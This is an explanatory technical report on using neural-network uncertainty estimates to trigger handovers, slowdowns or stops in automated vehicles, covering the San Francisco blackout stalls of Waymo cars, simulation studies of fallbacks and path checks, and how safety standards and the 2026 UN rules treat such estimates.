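On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may occasionally ask remote staff for a "confirmation check" before it proceeds. So many cars did this at the same time that the requests formed a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended its service in the area.

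Waymo emphasises that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports in its summary of a public hearing in March 2026 that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, and one of them delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. These figures do not contradict Waymo's, because Waymo counts crossings while the SFCTA counts cars. Without the number of crossings at which a car got stuck, Waymo's figure is weak evidence of reliability.

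Waymo describes the checks as a precaution from the early days of its service. It does not mention an uncertainty estimate or explain what leads a car to request a check. Some measure of the software's confidence may have contributed, but a fixed rule for certain junctions would fit the description equally well. The case is therefore not evidence for or against epistemic uncertainty as a trigger, but it is relevant to any trigger that sends cars' requests to a shared group of people.

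A remote team large enough for scattered requests can be too small when many cars need help at once. Suppose 1,500 cars each need help once an hour, at random times, and each request takes 30 seconds. On average, 12 or 13 staff are busy, and a team of 30 would almost never have a queue. If all 1,500 cars ask within the same minute, the same team can answer 60 requests a minute, and the last car waits about 25 minutes. These staffing figures are invented. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars.

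Using epistemic uncertainty as the trigger could make such a surge more likely. All the cars in a fleet usually run the same network, so if an unfamiliar scene pushes one car's uncertainty over the threshold, it will probably do the same to the others that encounter it. A power cut, a sudden snowfall or a new type of temporary sign could affect hundreds of cars at once. Measuring a single car's false-alarm rate on ordinary days would not reveal this risk.

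Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively and ask for help less often. This prepares them for the next power cut, but like adding trailers to the training data after somebody has found one, it addresses a problem already discovered. Waymo also told the hearing that it had introduced a triage system to put the most pressing problems first. Such a system needs a measure of urgency, because a car blocking an ambulance should come before one waiting at an empty junction, even if the second car's network is more uncertain.

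More staff may not be enough if the cars obstruct one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance handles each car as a separate case. An operator planning to use an uncertainty threshold would therefore have to test it with a whole fleet on the same street and count the simultaneous requests for help.

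## Does an automatic stop or cautious fallback make driving safer?

If neither the user nor remote staff can act in time, the car has to respond to a high uncertainty score by itself. In simulation, cautious responses have usually reduced collisions, but they have also left cars stationary so often that they completed fewer trips. Monitors that check the planned path directly have mostly done somewhat better than one that relied on uncertainty alone, but they can only protect against obstacles that the car's perception system has detected. The tests on real cars are small, and none gives a crash rate.

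### From slowing down to stopping

A stop is the most drastic of several possible responses. Each response needs different information about the surroundings and has different consequences if the alarm is false.

| Response | What the car must perceive | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Traffic behind | A slower trip |
| Leave a larger gap | The vehicle ahead | Other cars cut in |
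| Switch to a simpler planner | Lanes and obstacles | Clumsier driving |
| Stop on the hard shoulder | Free space on the shoulder and in every lane on the way | An unnecessary lane change, then a merge from standstill |
| Stop in the lane | The lane ahead and traffic behind | A stationary car in moving traffic |

Under the decision rule for handover thresholds, a response that causes little risk or disruption can start at a lower failure probability than one that causes more. Suppose thickening spray raises the uncertainty and the car slows from 130 to 100 km/h. Braking at 5 m/s², it could then stop in 77 metres instead of 130 metres. If a driver behind copies the slowdown 1.5 seconds late, the gap between them shrinks by only 12.5 metres.

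If the car brakes to a complete stop, the same delay uses up 54 metres, so a driver following one second behind, with a gap of 36 metres, would run into it. Once stopped, the car is also a hazard for everyone who arrives later, much like the overturned trailer. A driver at 130 km/h who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 185 metres to stop, and more on a wet road. Stopped cars can also harm people who are not on the road behind them, as when stalled Waymo cars held up an ambulance in San Francisco.

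Stopping on the hard shoulder avoids some of this danger, but it depends heavily on perception because the car has to find the shoulder, check that it is empty and cross any lanes in between. If the MRM uses the network whose uncertainty triggered it, the car makes this difficult manoeuvre using output that has just been flagged as unreliable. Stopping in the lane requires less perception, but the car still has to follow the road while it brakes. A manufacturer can reduce reliance on uncertain output by giving the fallback its own sensors and software, or by having the car prepare a stopping path before any alarm occurs.

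### A fallback that hardly moves

*Centaur* tested a cautious fallback on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. For each of 12,146 frames, a planner called Hydra-MDP received 1.5 seconds of sensor data and chose a path for the next four seconds from 8,192 candidates. NAVSIM scored the path as

$$\mathrm{PDMS} = \mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}+5\,\mathrm{EP}}{12}$$

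NC scores the car on avoiding collisions that are its own fault, and DAC on staying within the drivable area. TTC measures the time margin before a collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress. A car that stood still and got full marks for everything except progress would score 7/12, or 58%.

When uncertainty exceeded a threshold, the car fell back on a set of 20 paths with high average scores and took the one closest to its original plan. Three of the four triggers measured how evenly the planner's scores were spread across 100 individual paths (full entropy), groups of paths with similar predicted outcomes (semantic entropy) or five driving directions (cluster entropy). The fourth, KL divergence, measured disagreement between the planner's separate criteria, such as safety and progress.

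| Response and trigger | Failures detected | Collision avoidance | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | | 98.4 | 86.5 | 90.3 |
| Fallback, KL divergence | 41.3% | 99.1 | 9.6 | 63.1 |
| Fallback, full entropy | 61.7% | 99.6 | 13.2 | 65.9 |
| Fallback, semantic entropy | 62.5% | 99.7 | 10.4 | 65.3 |
| Fallback, cluster entropy | 62.8% | 99.7 | 8.2 | 64.2 |
| Retraining during the drive, cluster entropy | | 99.5 | 85.9 | 92.6 |

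Every fallback made the car less likely to cause a collision but lowered the overall score to little more than that of a stationary car. According to *Centaur*, cluster entropy, the best failure detector, scored lower than semantic entropy because it triggered the fallback most often. Among the three entropy measures, the better detectors scored lower, but KL divergence detected the fewest failures and still had the lowest score.

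The published figures are inconsistent, however. The detection test defines a failure as a score of zero and counts 15.6% of frames as failures. A planner with that many zeros could not average more than 84.4, but Hydra-MDP averaged 90.3. The detection figures also imply that cluster entropy exceeded its threshold on about 30% of frames. Even with no progress on those frames, average progress would have stayed above 56, far above the reported 8.2. Either the fallback ran on nearly every frame or the two tests used different data. The results are good evidence that a car that is cautious almost all the time drives badly, but they don't show how much an occasional fallback would degrade driving.

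The same paper directly tests evidential uncertainty by adding Amini and colleagues' regression method to TransFuser, a planner that outputs a single path, and using the epistemic uncertainty to trigger the fallback. The collision-avoidance score rose from 97.1 to 98.8 and the drivable-area score from 91.9 to 97.4, but progress fell from 79.3 to 13.1 and the overall score from 83.4 to 60.6. Semantic entropy gave a similarly low overall score of 59.9, so the evidential estimate had no clear advantage as a trigger.

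A replayed log can't show the full effect of stopping. The other road users follow their recorded movements, and the test ends after four seconds. The score counts only collisions that are the car's fault, so it may also leave out those where another driver hits the stopped car from behind. The safety gains could therefore be smaller in real traffic.

### Retraining the planner during the drive

*Centaur* proposes a different response to uncertainty: test-time training. The car keeps driving, but the planner slightly changes its weights so that its high scores are concentrated in fewer directions. In one example, as the car enters a roundabout, the planner selects a single high-scoring path to the left, although the other leftward paths score poorly. After the update, it selects a path to the right, which avoids a collision.

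The update takes three steps:

1. For each recent frame, the software computes the cluster entropy and the direction in which the weights would have to change to reduce it.
2. It averages these changes over the last four frames.
3. It makes one small update to the part of the network that scores paths and leaves the perception part unchanged.

This raised the overall score from 90.3 to 92.6, close to the recorded human drivers' 94.8, and hardly affected progress. In a separate evaluation with three training runs, cluster entropy averaged 92.1 and semantic entropy 91.9, so the choice of measure made little difference. With semantic entropy, the update increased computing time per frame from 244 to about 312 milliseconds, although a car could do some of this work in parallel.

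On 229 difficult frames, the score rose from 56.5 to 74.1. That gain is probably inflated, because the researchers chose these frames partly by finding ones where Hydra-MDP did badly, and almost any change to the planner would look like an improvement on them. In the 11 scenes where the car had to give way, for example to pedestrians, the score fell from 71.6 to 59.3.

Lower uncertainty does not make a plan correct. If the planner is uncertain which of two dangerous directions to take, the update can only make it more certain of one. In one failure the paper illustrates, the update could not change a confident wrong choice, so it would be unlikely to help if the perception system confidently misclassified a trailer as sky. Updating the weights also removes an advantage of evidential networks, because engineers could no longer reproduce the car's behaviour from one fixed set of weights.

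UniAD, another planner, can use hand-written penalties to adjust its path during a drive and avoid the obstacles and road edges it has predicted. In the same comparison, this adjustment lowered its overall score from 83.4 to 75.2 and its collision-avoidance score from 97.8 to 95.4. Errors in the predictions may have led to bad corrections.

### Stopping in simulated traffic

In a closed-loop simulation, the car's actions change what happens next, which they can't do in a replayed log. *AutoAgent0* used the CARLA simulator to compare ways of supervising a planner called SparseDriveV2 on 80 pairs of routes, each with an ordinary version and an unfamiliar one. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by penalties for collisions and other infractions. A route counts as a success only if the car finishes without a serious infraction, so a car that stops permanently fails.

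This test used a non-evidential uncertainty monitor that combined the entropy of the planner's scores for 32 candidate paths with the margin between the two best scores. After three high readings in a row, it sent a command to slow down at 2.5 m/s² and, if the warning persisted, to stop.

| Supervision | Driving score | Success, ordinary routes | Success, unfamiliar routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 75.0% | 52.5% |
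| Uncertainty monitor | 67.6 | 60.0% | 32.5% |
| Safe-distance rules | 69.5 | 66.2% | 45.0% |
| Optimiser that adjusts speed | 67.7 | 55.0% | 42.5% |
| Optimiser that adjusts speed and steering | 62.7 | 65.0% | 47.5% |
| Novelty trigger, language model may choose a stop | 51.0 | 52.5% | 45.0% |
| Novelty trigger, language model may choose other manoeuvres | 62.6 | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| Path checks with recovery manoeuvres | 80.7 | 82.5% | 85.0% |

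The uncertainty monitor raised the average driving score slightly but cut the number of successful routes from 102 to 74 out of 160. On ordinary routes, its driving score rose while its success rate fell, which suggests that the car sometimes stopped where it would otherwise have collided. On unfamiliar routes, where the monitor was meant to help, both measures fell, and its success rate was the lowest of all the methods.

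The uncertainty monitor failed to give adequate warning in two recorded encounters. It never triggered when animals crossed the road, and its warning was too brief in the pedestrian collision described earlier. The simulated system ran at 20 updates a second, so if the monitor ran at the same rate, the three updates it needed would take only about 0.15 seconds.

The comparison puts the simpler monitors at a disadvantage. A braking request replaced the planner's path only if it passed a check and scored higher, and the score rewarded progress. During the animal crossing, the safe-distance rules triggered a braking request, but the planner's original path scored higher and the car kept going. Monitors that could brake the car directly might have prevented more collisions, but they would probably also have left more cars stalled.

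The best method checked the planned path against obstacles found by a separate detector. If the planner offered no acceptable path, a language model chose from 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing an obstacle in the next lane. Adding these manoeuvres to the novelty trigger raised its success rate on unfamiliar routes from 45% to 60%, so what the car can do after an alarm matters a great deal, even when the trigger stays the same.

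A further experiment on the full set of 200 routes separated the effect of braking from that of the recovery manoeuvres.

| Version | Collisions per route | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| Path checks, braking if no path passes | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| The same, with improved detection | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| The same, with recovery manoeuvres | 0.145 | 83.4% |

Path checks and braking removed almost four fifths of the collisions, though slightly fewer routes were completed successfully. This reduction is the clearest evidence in these tests that a cautious fallback can prevent crashes. Better detection then reduced collisions further and increased the number of successful routes. The recovery manoeuvres helped more cars finish but nearly tripled the remaining collisions, because moving around an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it.

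In a sample of 34 routes, raising the required path score from 0.43 to 0.84 reduced collisions from 0.059 per route to zero, but the number of cars that ran out of time rose from 2 to 12. A manufacturer that counted only collisions would choose the stricter setting, even though it would leave many more cars stationary on the road.

The method is also further from use in a real car than its scores suggest. The simulator paused while the language model chose a manoeuvre, which took a median of 4.7 seconds in a separate timing test. A real car at 50 km/h would travel 65 metres in that time. If the search finds no acceptable manoeuvre, the car brakes, even if braking would fail the same check.

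### Two cars on test tracks

The earliest of these tests used a real car. Liu, Amini and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Robust LiDAR-Based End-to-End Navigation*, trained an evidential network to steer a Toyota Prius from lidar data, using 29 kilometres of suburban driving. At each moment the network predicted the steering for the car's current position and for several points further ahead. When the car reached one of those points, it therefore had several predictions for it, made at different times. The software averaged them with weights based on their epistemic uncertainty:

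$$\hat{x} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i x_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu_i]}$$

Here $x_i$ is a steering prediction and $\mathrm{Var}[\mu_i]$ is its epistemic variance. Suppose the lidar fails, and the newest prediction has a variance of 4 while three earlier ones each have a variance of 0.04. The newest prediction then gets a weight of 0.3%, compared with 25% in a plain average.

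Liu and colleagues drove the car around a test track and deliberately made the lidar fail every 50 metres. They report that the evidential weights reduced how often a person had to take over. With a plain average, the failed predictions continued to affect the steering for some distance. The evidence is limited because they repeated the trials only twice and marked the takeovers on maps of the track without giving totals. In another test, the car started at an angle to the road and had ten seconds to straighten out. It succeeded 89% of the time with either evidential weights or a plain average, and 86% of the time with an ordinary network without averaging.

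This response suits a brief sensor failure, since predictions made a moment earlier are still useful, but it could be harmful in front of an unfamiliar obstacle. If an overturned trailer raised the uncertainty of the newest prediction, the software would give more weight to predictions made before the trailer came into view, which would direct the car straight ahead. The software therefore needs to identify why uncertainty has risen before it can select a safe response.

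In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) had a driverless racing car respond to uncertainty by changing speed. The car follows tracks marked by traffic cones. A neural network used camera images to classify the road ahead as straight or as an easy, medium or hard turn to the left or right. It was a random-set network, which can assign belief to a group of classes, such as "medium or hard left", without dividing it between them. It classified 75.5% of test images correctly, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary network.

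The car's software then adjusted the requested speed according to the entropy of the prediction:

| Entropy | Speed allowed |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | Throttle off |

With seven classes, entropy can't exceed 2.81 bits, so the car drives at full speed until its prediction is very uncertain. A rise from 2.59 to 2.61 bits then takes it from 60% speed to no throttle. Entropy also rises when the scene is ambiguous, so the car would slow down for a turn on the border between medium and hard even if its network had been trained on many similar turns.

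On a normal course, the car kept close to full speed for the first 35 seconds, then slowed in the more complex turns and sometimes nearly stopped. It slowed far more often where the team had scattered or knocked over cones. Manchingal and colleagues describe this as a test in a live control loop, and it shows that uncertainty can control a vehicle's speed in real time. They conclude that adjusting speed this way makes driving safer, but they did not compare crashes, departures from the track or lap times with and without the adjustment. Near-stops on a familiar course are also a much bigger problem on a motorway than on a track with one car.

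### Path checks and uncertainty together

A path check tests for danger more directly than an uncertainty trigger does. If the planned path passes through a detected pedestrian, the car can reject it even when the planner has no uncertainty about it. The reason for the alarm is also easy to inspect afterwards, but the check only covers the dangers in its rules.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) shows this in a simple highway simulation. The car received faulty commands to skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use up its fuel allowance. Three monitors that checked only driving safety, such as the distance to other vehicles, detected none of these faults. With one of these monitors, which intervened about 50 times per run, the car completed only 40% of its missions, slightly fewer than the 44% it completed without a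 monitor. With a monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission, it completed 73%. None of these monitors measured uncertainty, but any rule about obstacles has the same limitation if perception doesn't report the obstacle.

The overturned trailer could defeat a path check if the network marks it as road, because the planned path would then look clear. When *AutoAgent0* replaced its detections with the simulator's exact record of the scene, the success rate rose from 83.4% to 90.3%, so missed and false detections were still a major source of failures. An optional part of its software looks for missed objects without using an uncertainty estimate. It finds groups of lidar points above the ground that match no detected object, then has a language model inspect that part of the camera image. A trailer that the camera network misreads could still produce such a group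 of points.

Uncertainty can also help a path check by changing how much room the car leaves. Suppose the network places an unfamiliar object 40 metres ahead with an epistemic standard deviation of 2 metres. The planner could treat it as 36 metres away, two standard deviations closer, and start braking earlier. If uncertainty rises across the whole scene, the car could slow down and increase its gap to the vehicle ahead. It would stop only if the path check also failed, or if no acceptable path remained.

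Adding a second trigger helps only when it catches failures the first one misses. If a path check catches 80% of dangerous plans, an uncertainty trigger catches 50%, and their misses are independent, together they catch 90%. If they miss the same plans because they use the same perception network, together they may still catch only 80%. In either case the uncertainty trigger can add false alarms, which is a reason to connect it to slowing down before connecting it to a stop.

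Engineers have designed systems that combine the two approaches. *AutoAgent0* cites Fallback-Safe MPC, which pairs a calibrated perception monitor with a planner that always keeps a workable fallback available, so the car already has one when perception becomes unreliable. It also cites SODA-MPC, which switches to more conservative control when an ensemble's calibrated uncertainty is high. To test whether evidential uncertainty improves such a design, researchers would have to run the path check with and without it on the same routes, and count collisions from behind and unnecessary stops as well as the crashes it prevents.

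## What do safety standards ask for, and where can an uncertainty estimate enter?

Before a manufacturer can sell a car that slows down, stops or hands over control when its network is uncertain, it has to convince an assessor that the whole system is safe enough. International standards and the new UN rules set out what this safety argument has to cover but leave much of the choice of evidence to the manufacturer, so an uncertainty estimate could enter the argument in several places. It is most promising for finding hazards during development and monitoring a fleet on the road, and weakest as direct proof of a low failure rate.

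### Known, unknown and hazardous

ISO released ISO 21448 as a preliminary specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. As Patel and colleagues describe, it sorts the driving scenarios within an ODD into four numbered areas. The examples in the table come from the wet motorway.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: an ordinary lorry ahead in daylight | Area 2: spray that hides lane edges, which engineers have already studied |
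| **Unknown** | Area 4: an odd sculpture by the road that nobody has recorded and that causes no error | Area 3: an overturned trailer that nobody has recorded and that the network reads as road |

The manufacturer has to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. "Known" refers to what the engineers know, which can differ from what the network has learned. If an engineer adds overturned trailers to the list of hazards, the scenario moves from area 3 to area 2, but the network will still misread the next trailer. Conversely, the network may have trained on thousands of images of a certain road surface, and have low epistemic uncertainty about it, before anyone notices that the surface causes mistakes. A list of scenes with high epistemic uncertainty is therefore not a list of the scenarios in area 3.

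The standard also describes how a triggering condition exposes an insufficiency in the system, which leads to hazardous behaviour. Patel and Jung (2025), in *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory*, give the example of a car with lidar that is about to overtake a cyclist on a country road in rain and fog while a lorry approaches. Fog is one triggering condition. The insufficiencies are that lidar works less well in fog and that the network had too little foggy training data. The hazardous behaviour could be a wrong estimate of the cyclist's position. Epistemic uncertainty might reveal the lack of training data, but it can't be expected to reveal the lidar's physical limits.

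Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, give a simplified version of the whole process:

1. Engineers specify the function and analyse the harm it could cause.
2. For each risk that is too high, they look for triggering conditions and check how the system would respond. If the response isn't acceptable, they change the function and start again.
3. In verification, they test the known hazardous scenarios.
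4. In validation, they search for unknown hazardous scenarios. Any they find become known.
5. They estimate how likely the car is to encounter the unknown ones that remain, and either accept this risk or change the function.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains that the standard requires quantitative acceptance criteria for each safety goal, along with validation targets, which are measurable values that a manufacturer can use to argue that it has met the criteria. Suppose the criterion is at most one collision with a stationary obstacle per 10 million hours. If a car meets such an obstacle once per 1,000 hours, and every missed obstacle leads to a collision, the validation target could be that perception misses at most 1 in 10,000. If obstacles turn out to appear every 100 hours, the car could meet this target and still have ten times as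 many collisions as the criterion allows.

Burton writes the general condition as

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,A(i)\,\wedge\,G(i)} P(i)}{\sum_{i:\,A(i)} P(i)} \ge AC$$

Here *P*(*i*) is the probability of meeting input *i* in the ODD. *A*(*i*) means that the safety case's assumptions hold for that input, for example that the camera lens is clean. *G*(*i*) means that the output meets its guarantee, for example that the system detects an obstacle in its lane. The fraction is the probability that the output meets its guarantee when the assumptions hold, and *AC* is the lowest acceptable value.

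Nobody can fully measure *P* for public roads, so manufacturers use the failure rate on a test set. That rate depends on the mix of test scenes. Suppose a network fails on 0.1% of dry scenes and 5% of rainy ones. If 1% of the test scenes are rainy, its failure rate is about 0.15%. On roads where 20% of scenes are rainy, the same network would fail on 1.08% of scenes, about seven times as often.

ISO 21448 requires the manufacturer to evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios explicitly and to use statistical testing to prove that the risk from unknown ones is low enough, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but provides no way to determine how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur.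 At a UN working party in September 2025, a Tsinghua University researcher proposed an index that would address part of this problem, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *SOTIF and ADS Driving Safety Evaluations* (2025). The index would measure how complete the list of known unsafe scenarios is and how credible the checks for unknown ones are. Its levels would rise in steps, as vehicle emission standards do.

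### Standards for AI and for whole vehicles

ISO 21448 applies whether or not a function uses a neural network. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI components in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), not a full standard, and it adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components whose behaviour comes from data. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, set requirements for the data sets, analyse errors in the component's outputs, and keep the supporting argument up to date after release. An uncertainty estimate could be one of the outputs these requirements cover, or part of a safety measure around the network.

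UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, lists what a safety case for an autonomous product has to address but sets no pass mark for performance. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements from the road that can show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing complete Level 3 and Level 4 systems.

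Using several standards at once can leave gaps between them. ISO 26262 lets engineers rate a component "QM" (quality management), which usually means they don't consider it relevant to safety. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, warn that AI components with this rating can still contribute to the kinds of hazards ISO 21448 covers. An uncertainty estimate could easily be rated QM if developers first add it as a diagnostic output for their own use. Once it can trigger a handover, its errors can cause an unnecessary stop or a missed warning, so it needs its own safety analysis.

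### The UN rules of June 2026

The vote on 24 June 2026 covered two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Regulation No. 185 will take longer to enter into force than the roughly one month expected for the rules in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July opened a six-month period for objections, and the regulation counts as adopted only when that period ends, at the end of January 2027.

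The rules are close in spirit to UL 4600. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an article from a law firm, explains that the draft relied on a safety case instead of a single performance metric. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said much the same in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs: the texts depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass and fail criteria. They place several duties on the manufacturer:

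- It must run an audited safety management system, meaning company processes for finding and controlling risks.
- Its safety case must draw on simulation, track tests and road tests, and its simulation tools must meet credibility criteria. The system has to drive at least as well as a competent human.
- It must describe how the system responds to failures, for example through redundant parts, a fallback or the removal of some automated functions.
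- It must monitor the system in service, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and use what it learns to revise its analysis of hazards.

The published summaries of these texts and of the draft guidance do not mention a network's estimate of its own uncertainty. The closest requirements concern limits that people define. Manufacturers have to describe the ODD, including its roads, weather and traffic, and, according to FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, explain the system's limitations to users. A manufacturer could still put an uncertainty trigger in its safety case, since the rules leave each manufacturer to justify its own design.

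Assessors would probably test such a trigger as well. One proposal for the guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would let them choose test scenarios inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. An assessor could therefore put an unrecorded kind of obstacle in the lane and see whether the trigger fires. Another proposal, on how many tests of the fallback are sufficient, drops an earlier reference to statistical methods for choosing the sample size and encourages manufacturers to explain why they chose their scenarios and how many they ran. This gives manufacturers more freedom but makes safety cases harder to compare. The guidance is not final, and the vehicle-regulation forum is due to consider it in November 2026.

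China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, is more specific about the fallback. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a Level 3 car must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) if its user fails to take over, and must be able to change lanes while doing so. The standard will apply to new vehicle types first and to all types from July 2028.

Britain's draft safety principles of June 2026 include one on recognising limits. Fixed checks on rain or map position could satisfy such a principle only for limits that somebody has written down. A manufacturer that used an uncertainty estimate to cover other limits would have to show that the estimate rises when the vehicle reaches them.

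### Four roles in the argument

An uncertainty estimate can support four claims in a safety case. Each needs its own evidence, so a good result for one does not support the others.

| Role | Claim | Evidence needed | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding triggering conditions | Reviewing high-uncertainty scenes uncovers hazards that other methods miss | Hazards found per 1,000 scenes reviewed, compared with other ways of choosing scenes | Most hazardous scenes have low uncertainty |
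| Runtime measure | The monitor and the car's response reduce harm | Detection rate, false-alarm rate and success of handovers within the ODD | The monitor misses the same objects as perception, or false alarms cause as much harm as the monitor prevents |
| Field signal | Uncertainty across the fleet rises soon after the safety case's assumptions stop holding | Time taken to detect known past changes, and the size of normal variation | A dangerous change leaves the estimate where it was |
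| Direct evidence | Low uncertainty shows that the failure rate meets the acceptance criterion | A measured link between uncertainty and failure that is accurate at very low failure rates | The network makes confident errors, or the values depend on training settings |

#### Finding triggering conditions

Manufacturers record far more driving than people can review, so they need a way to pick out potentially hazardous scenes. Suk and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty as a Criterion for SOTIF Evaluation of Deep Learning Models*, propose epistemic uncertainty as an additional criterion for this purpose under ISO 21448. They apply it to predicting other road users' paths, with a model that needs only one pass. They report that, in experiments with data from the CARLA simulator, the criterion detected insufficiencies in unknown and potentially hazardous scenarios, which could then prompt further training.

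In the standard's terms, this moves scenarios from area 3 to area 2. This is a sensible use of the estimate because a false alarm only adds some reviewing time. The evidence is still limited to a simulator, where every scenario comes from a catalogue that somebody built. Further training also changes the network, so the manufacturer has to repeat at least some of the tests that supported the old version.

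Other work on triggering conditions starts from what people already know. *PeSOTIF* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022) collects images of rare traffic situations from several sources, chosen for the triggering conditions for perception they contain. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with probabilities for how they affect one another, and recommends that safety experts supply its initial structure. An uncertainty estimate could complement both methods by helping to find scenes that no expert had thought of.

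Finding many hazards does not show that few remain. Suppose a manufacturer has a million recorded clips, of which 100 contain an unknown hazard. Annotators review the 10,000 clips with the highest uncertainty and find 40 of the hazards. A random 10,000 would have contained about one, so the uncertainty estimate has been very useful. But the other 60 hazards are in the remaining 990,000 clips, all with lower uncertainty. If annotators then check a random 10,000 of those, they will more likely than not find no hazards, and might wrongly conclude that they have found nearly everything.

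#### Reducing harm at runtime

Burton's account of how failures happen has a place for runtime monitors. A network's error becomes a safety-related failure only if later processing doesn't compensate for it. One way to compensate is to suppress outputs for unfamiliar inputs, and others are redundant calculations and plausibility checks. To claim credit for a monitor of this kind, the manufacturer has to show how much harm it prevents and how much it adds:

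$$H_{\text{after}} = H\,[1 - d(1-r)] + F q$$

*H* is the number of harmful failures without the monitor, and *d* is the share that the monitor detects in advance. As in the decision rule for thresholds, *r* is the share of failures that a handover does not prevent. *F* is the number of false alarms, and *q* is the probability that an unnecessary handover causes comparable harm.

Suppose one harmful failure occurs per 10,000 hours without the monitor, *d* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.2. The monitor then reduces this to 0.28. But at the earlier rate of 3.6 false alarms an hour, it also causes 36,000 unnecessary handovers in the same period. If one in 100,000 of these causes harm, the total is 0.64 harmful events, still fewer than without the monitor. If one in 50,000 does, the total is back to 1 and the monitor provides no net benefit. A safety case that reports only the detection rate would not show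 whether the monitor reduces harm overall.

Borg and colleagues produced a complete safety case for SMIRK, a smaller system with a monitor. SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system that runs in a simulator and stops for pedestrians. It finds them with YOLO, a fast object detector, and relies on out-of-distribution detection as a runtime safeguard. The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York. Its six stages cover the scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and produce 34 pieces of evidence. The safety case was large even though Borg and colleagues deliberately chose a minimal ODD.

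SMIRK shows that a safety argument that includes such a monitor can be written out in full and opened to inspection. It is only a partial model for a Level 3 car, because an emergency brake that ignores an unfamiliar object leaves the braking to a driver who should already be watching the road. In a Level 3 car the user may be reading, so the safety case would also have to cover takeover requests, MRMs and everything that can go wrong during them.

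#### Watching a fleet for lapsed assumptions

A safety case rests on assumptions about the road that can stop being true. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, note that the environment can shift and create conditions that nobody considered during design. A city might introduce a new type of temporary sign, or electric scooters might become common where they were once rare. The UN rules require monitoring in service, which is meant to catch such changes, and a fleet's uncertainty readings could give an early sign of them.

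Monitoring is more sensitive when it pools data from many cars than when it watches a single car. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive eight hours a day and normally record one high-uncertainty event per 200 hours. That is 40 events a day for the fleet, but only one every 25 days for each car. If a new road sign raises the rate by half, the fleet records 60 events a day. Random variation in a count of 40 is typically about six, so engineers could notice the rise within a day or two. A storm can affect hundreds of cars at once, which increases normal variation, so engineers would have to compare days with similar weather.

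False alarms matter less here than in a car, because they lead to an investigation, not a driver takeover. Missed changes matter more. If other drivers begin to cut in more aggressively, the perception system still encounters familiar cars, and its uncertainty may not change. The manufacturer would also need other indicators, such as hard braking, requests for remote help and disagreements between lidar and camera. Each software update can also change the scale of the uncertainty values, so the manufacturer has to measure the normal level again after every release.

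Under the UN rules, a rise in uncertainty would not necessarily oblige the manufacturer to act. SAE International has proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, under which a loss of performance counts as an unreasonable risk only after its frequency and severity within the declared operational design domain (ODD) have been analysed. Under this wording, the manufacturer would still have to find out whether the new signs led to errors and how serious they were.

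#### Using the number as proof

The most ambitious claim is that low uncertainty itself shows a system is safe. Burton's framework includes something similar, listing ordinary calibration of a network's predicted probabilities among the guarantees a safety case might require. Engineers can check this calibration with labelled data. Vacuity has no comparable guarantee, because the usual evidential losses make it depend partly on the regulariser's weight.

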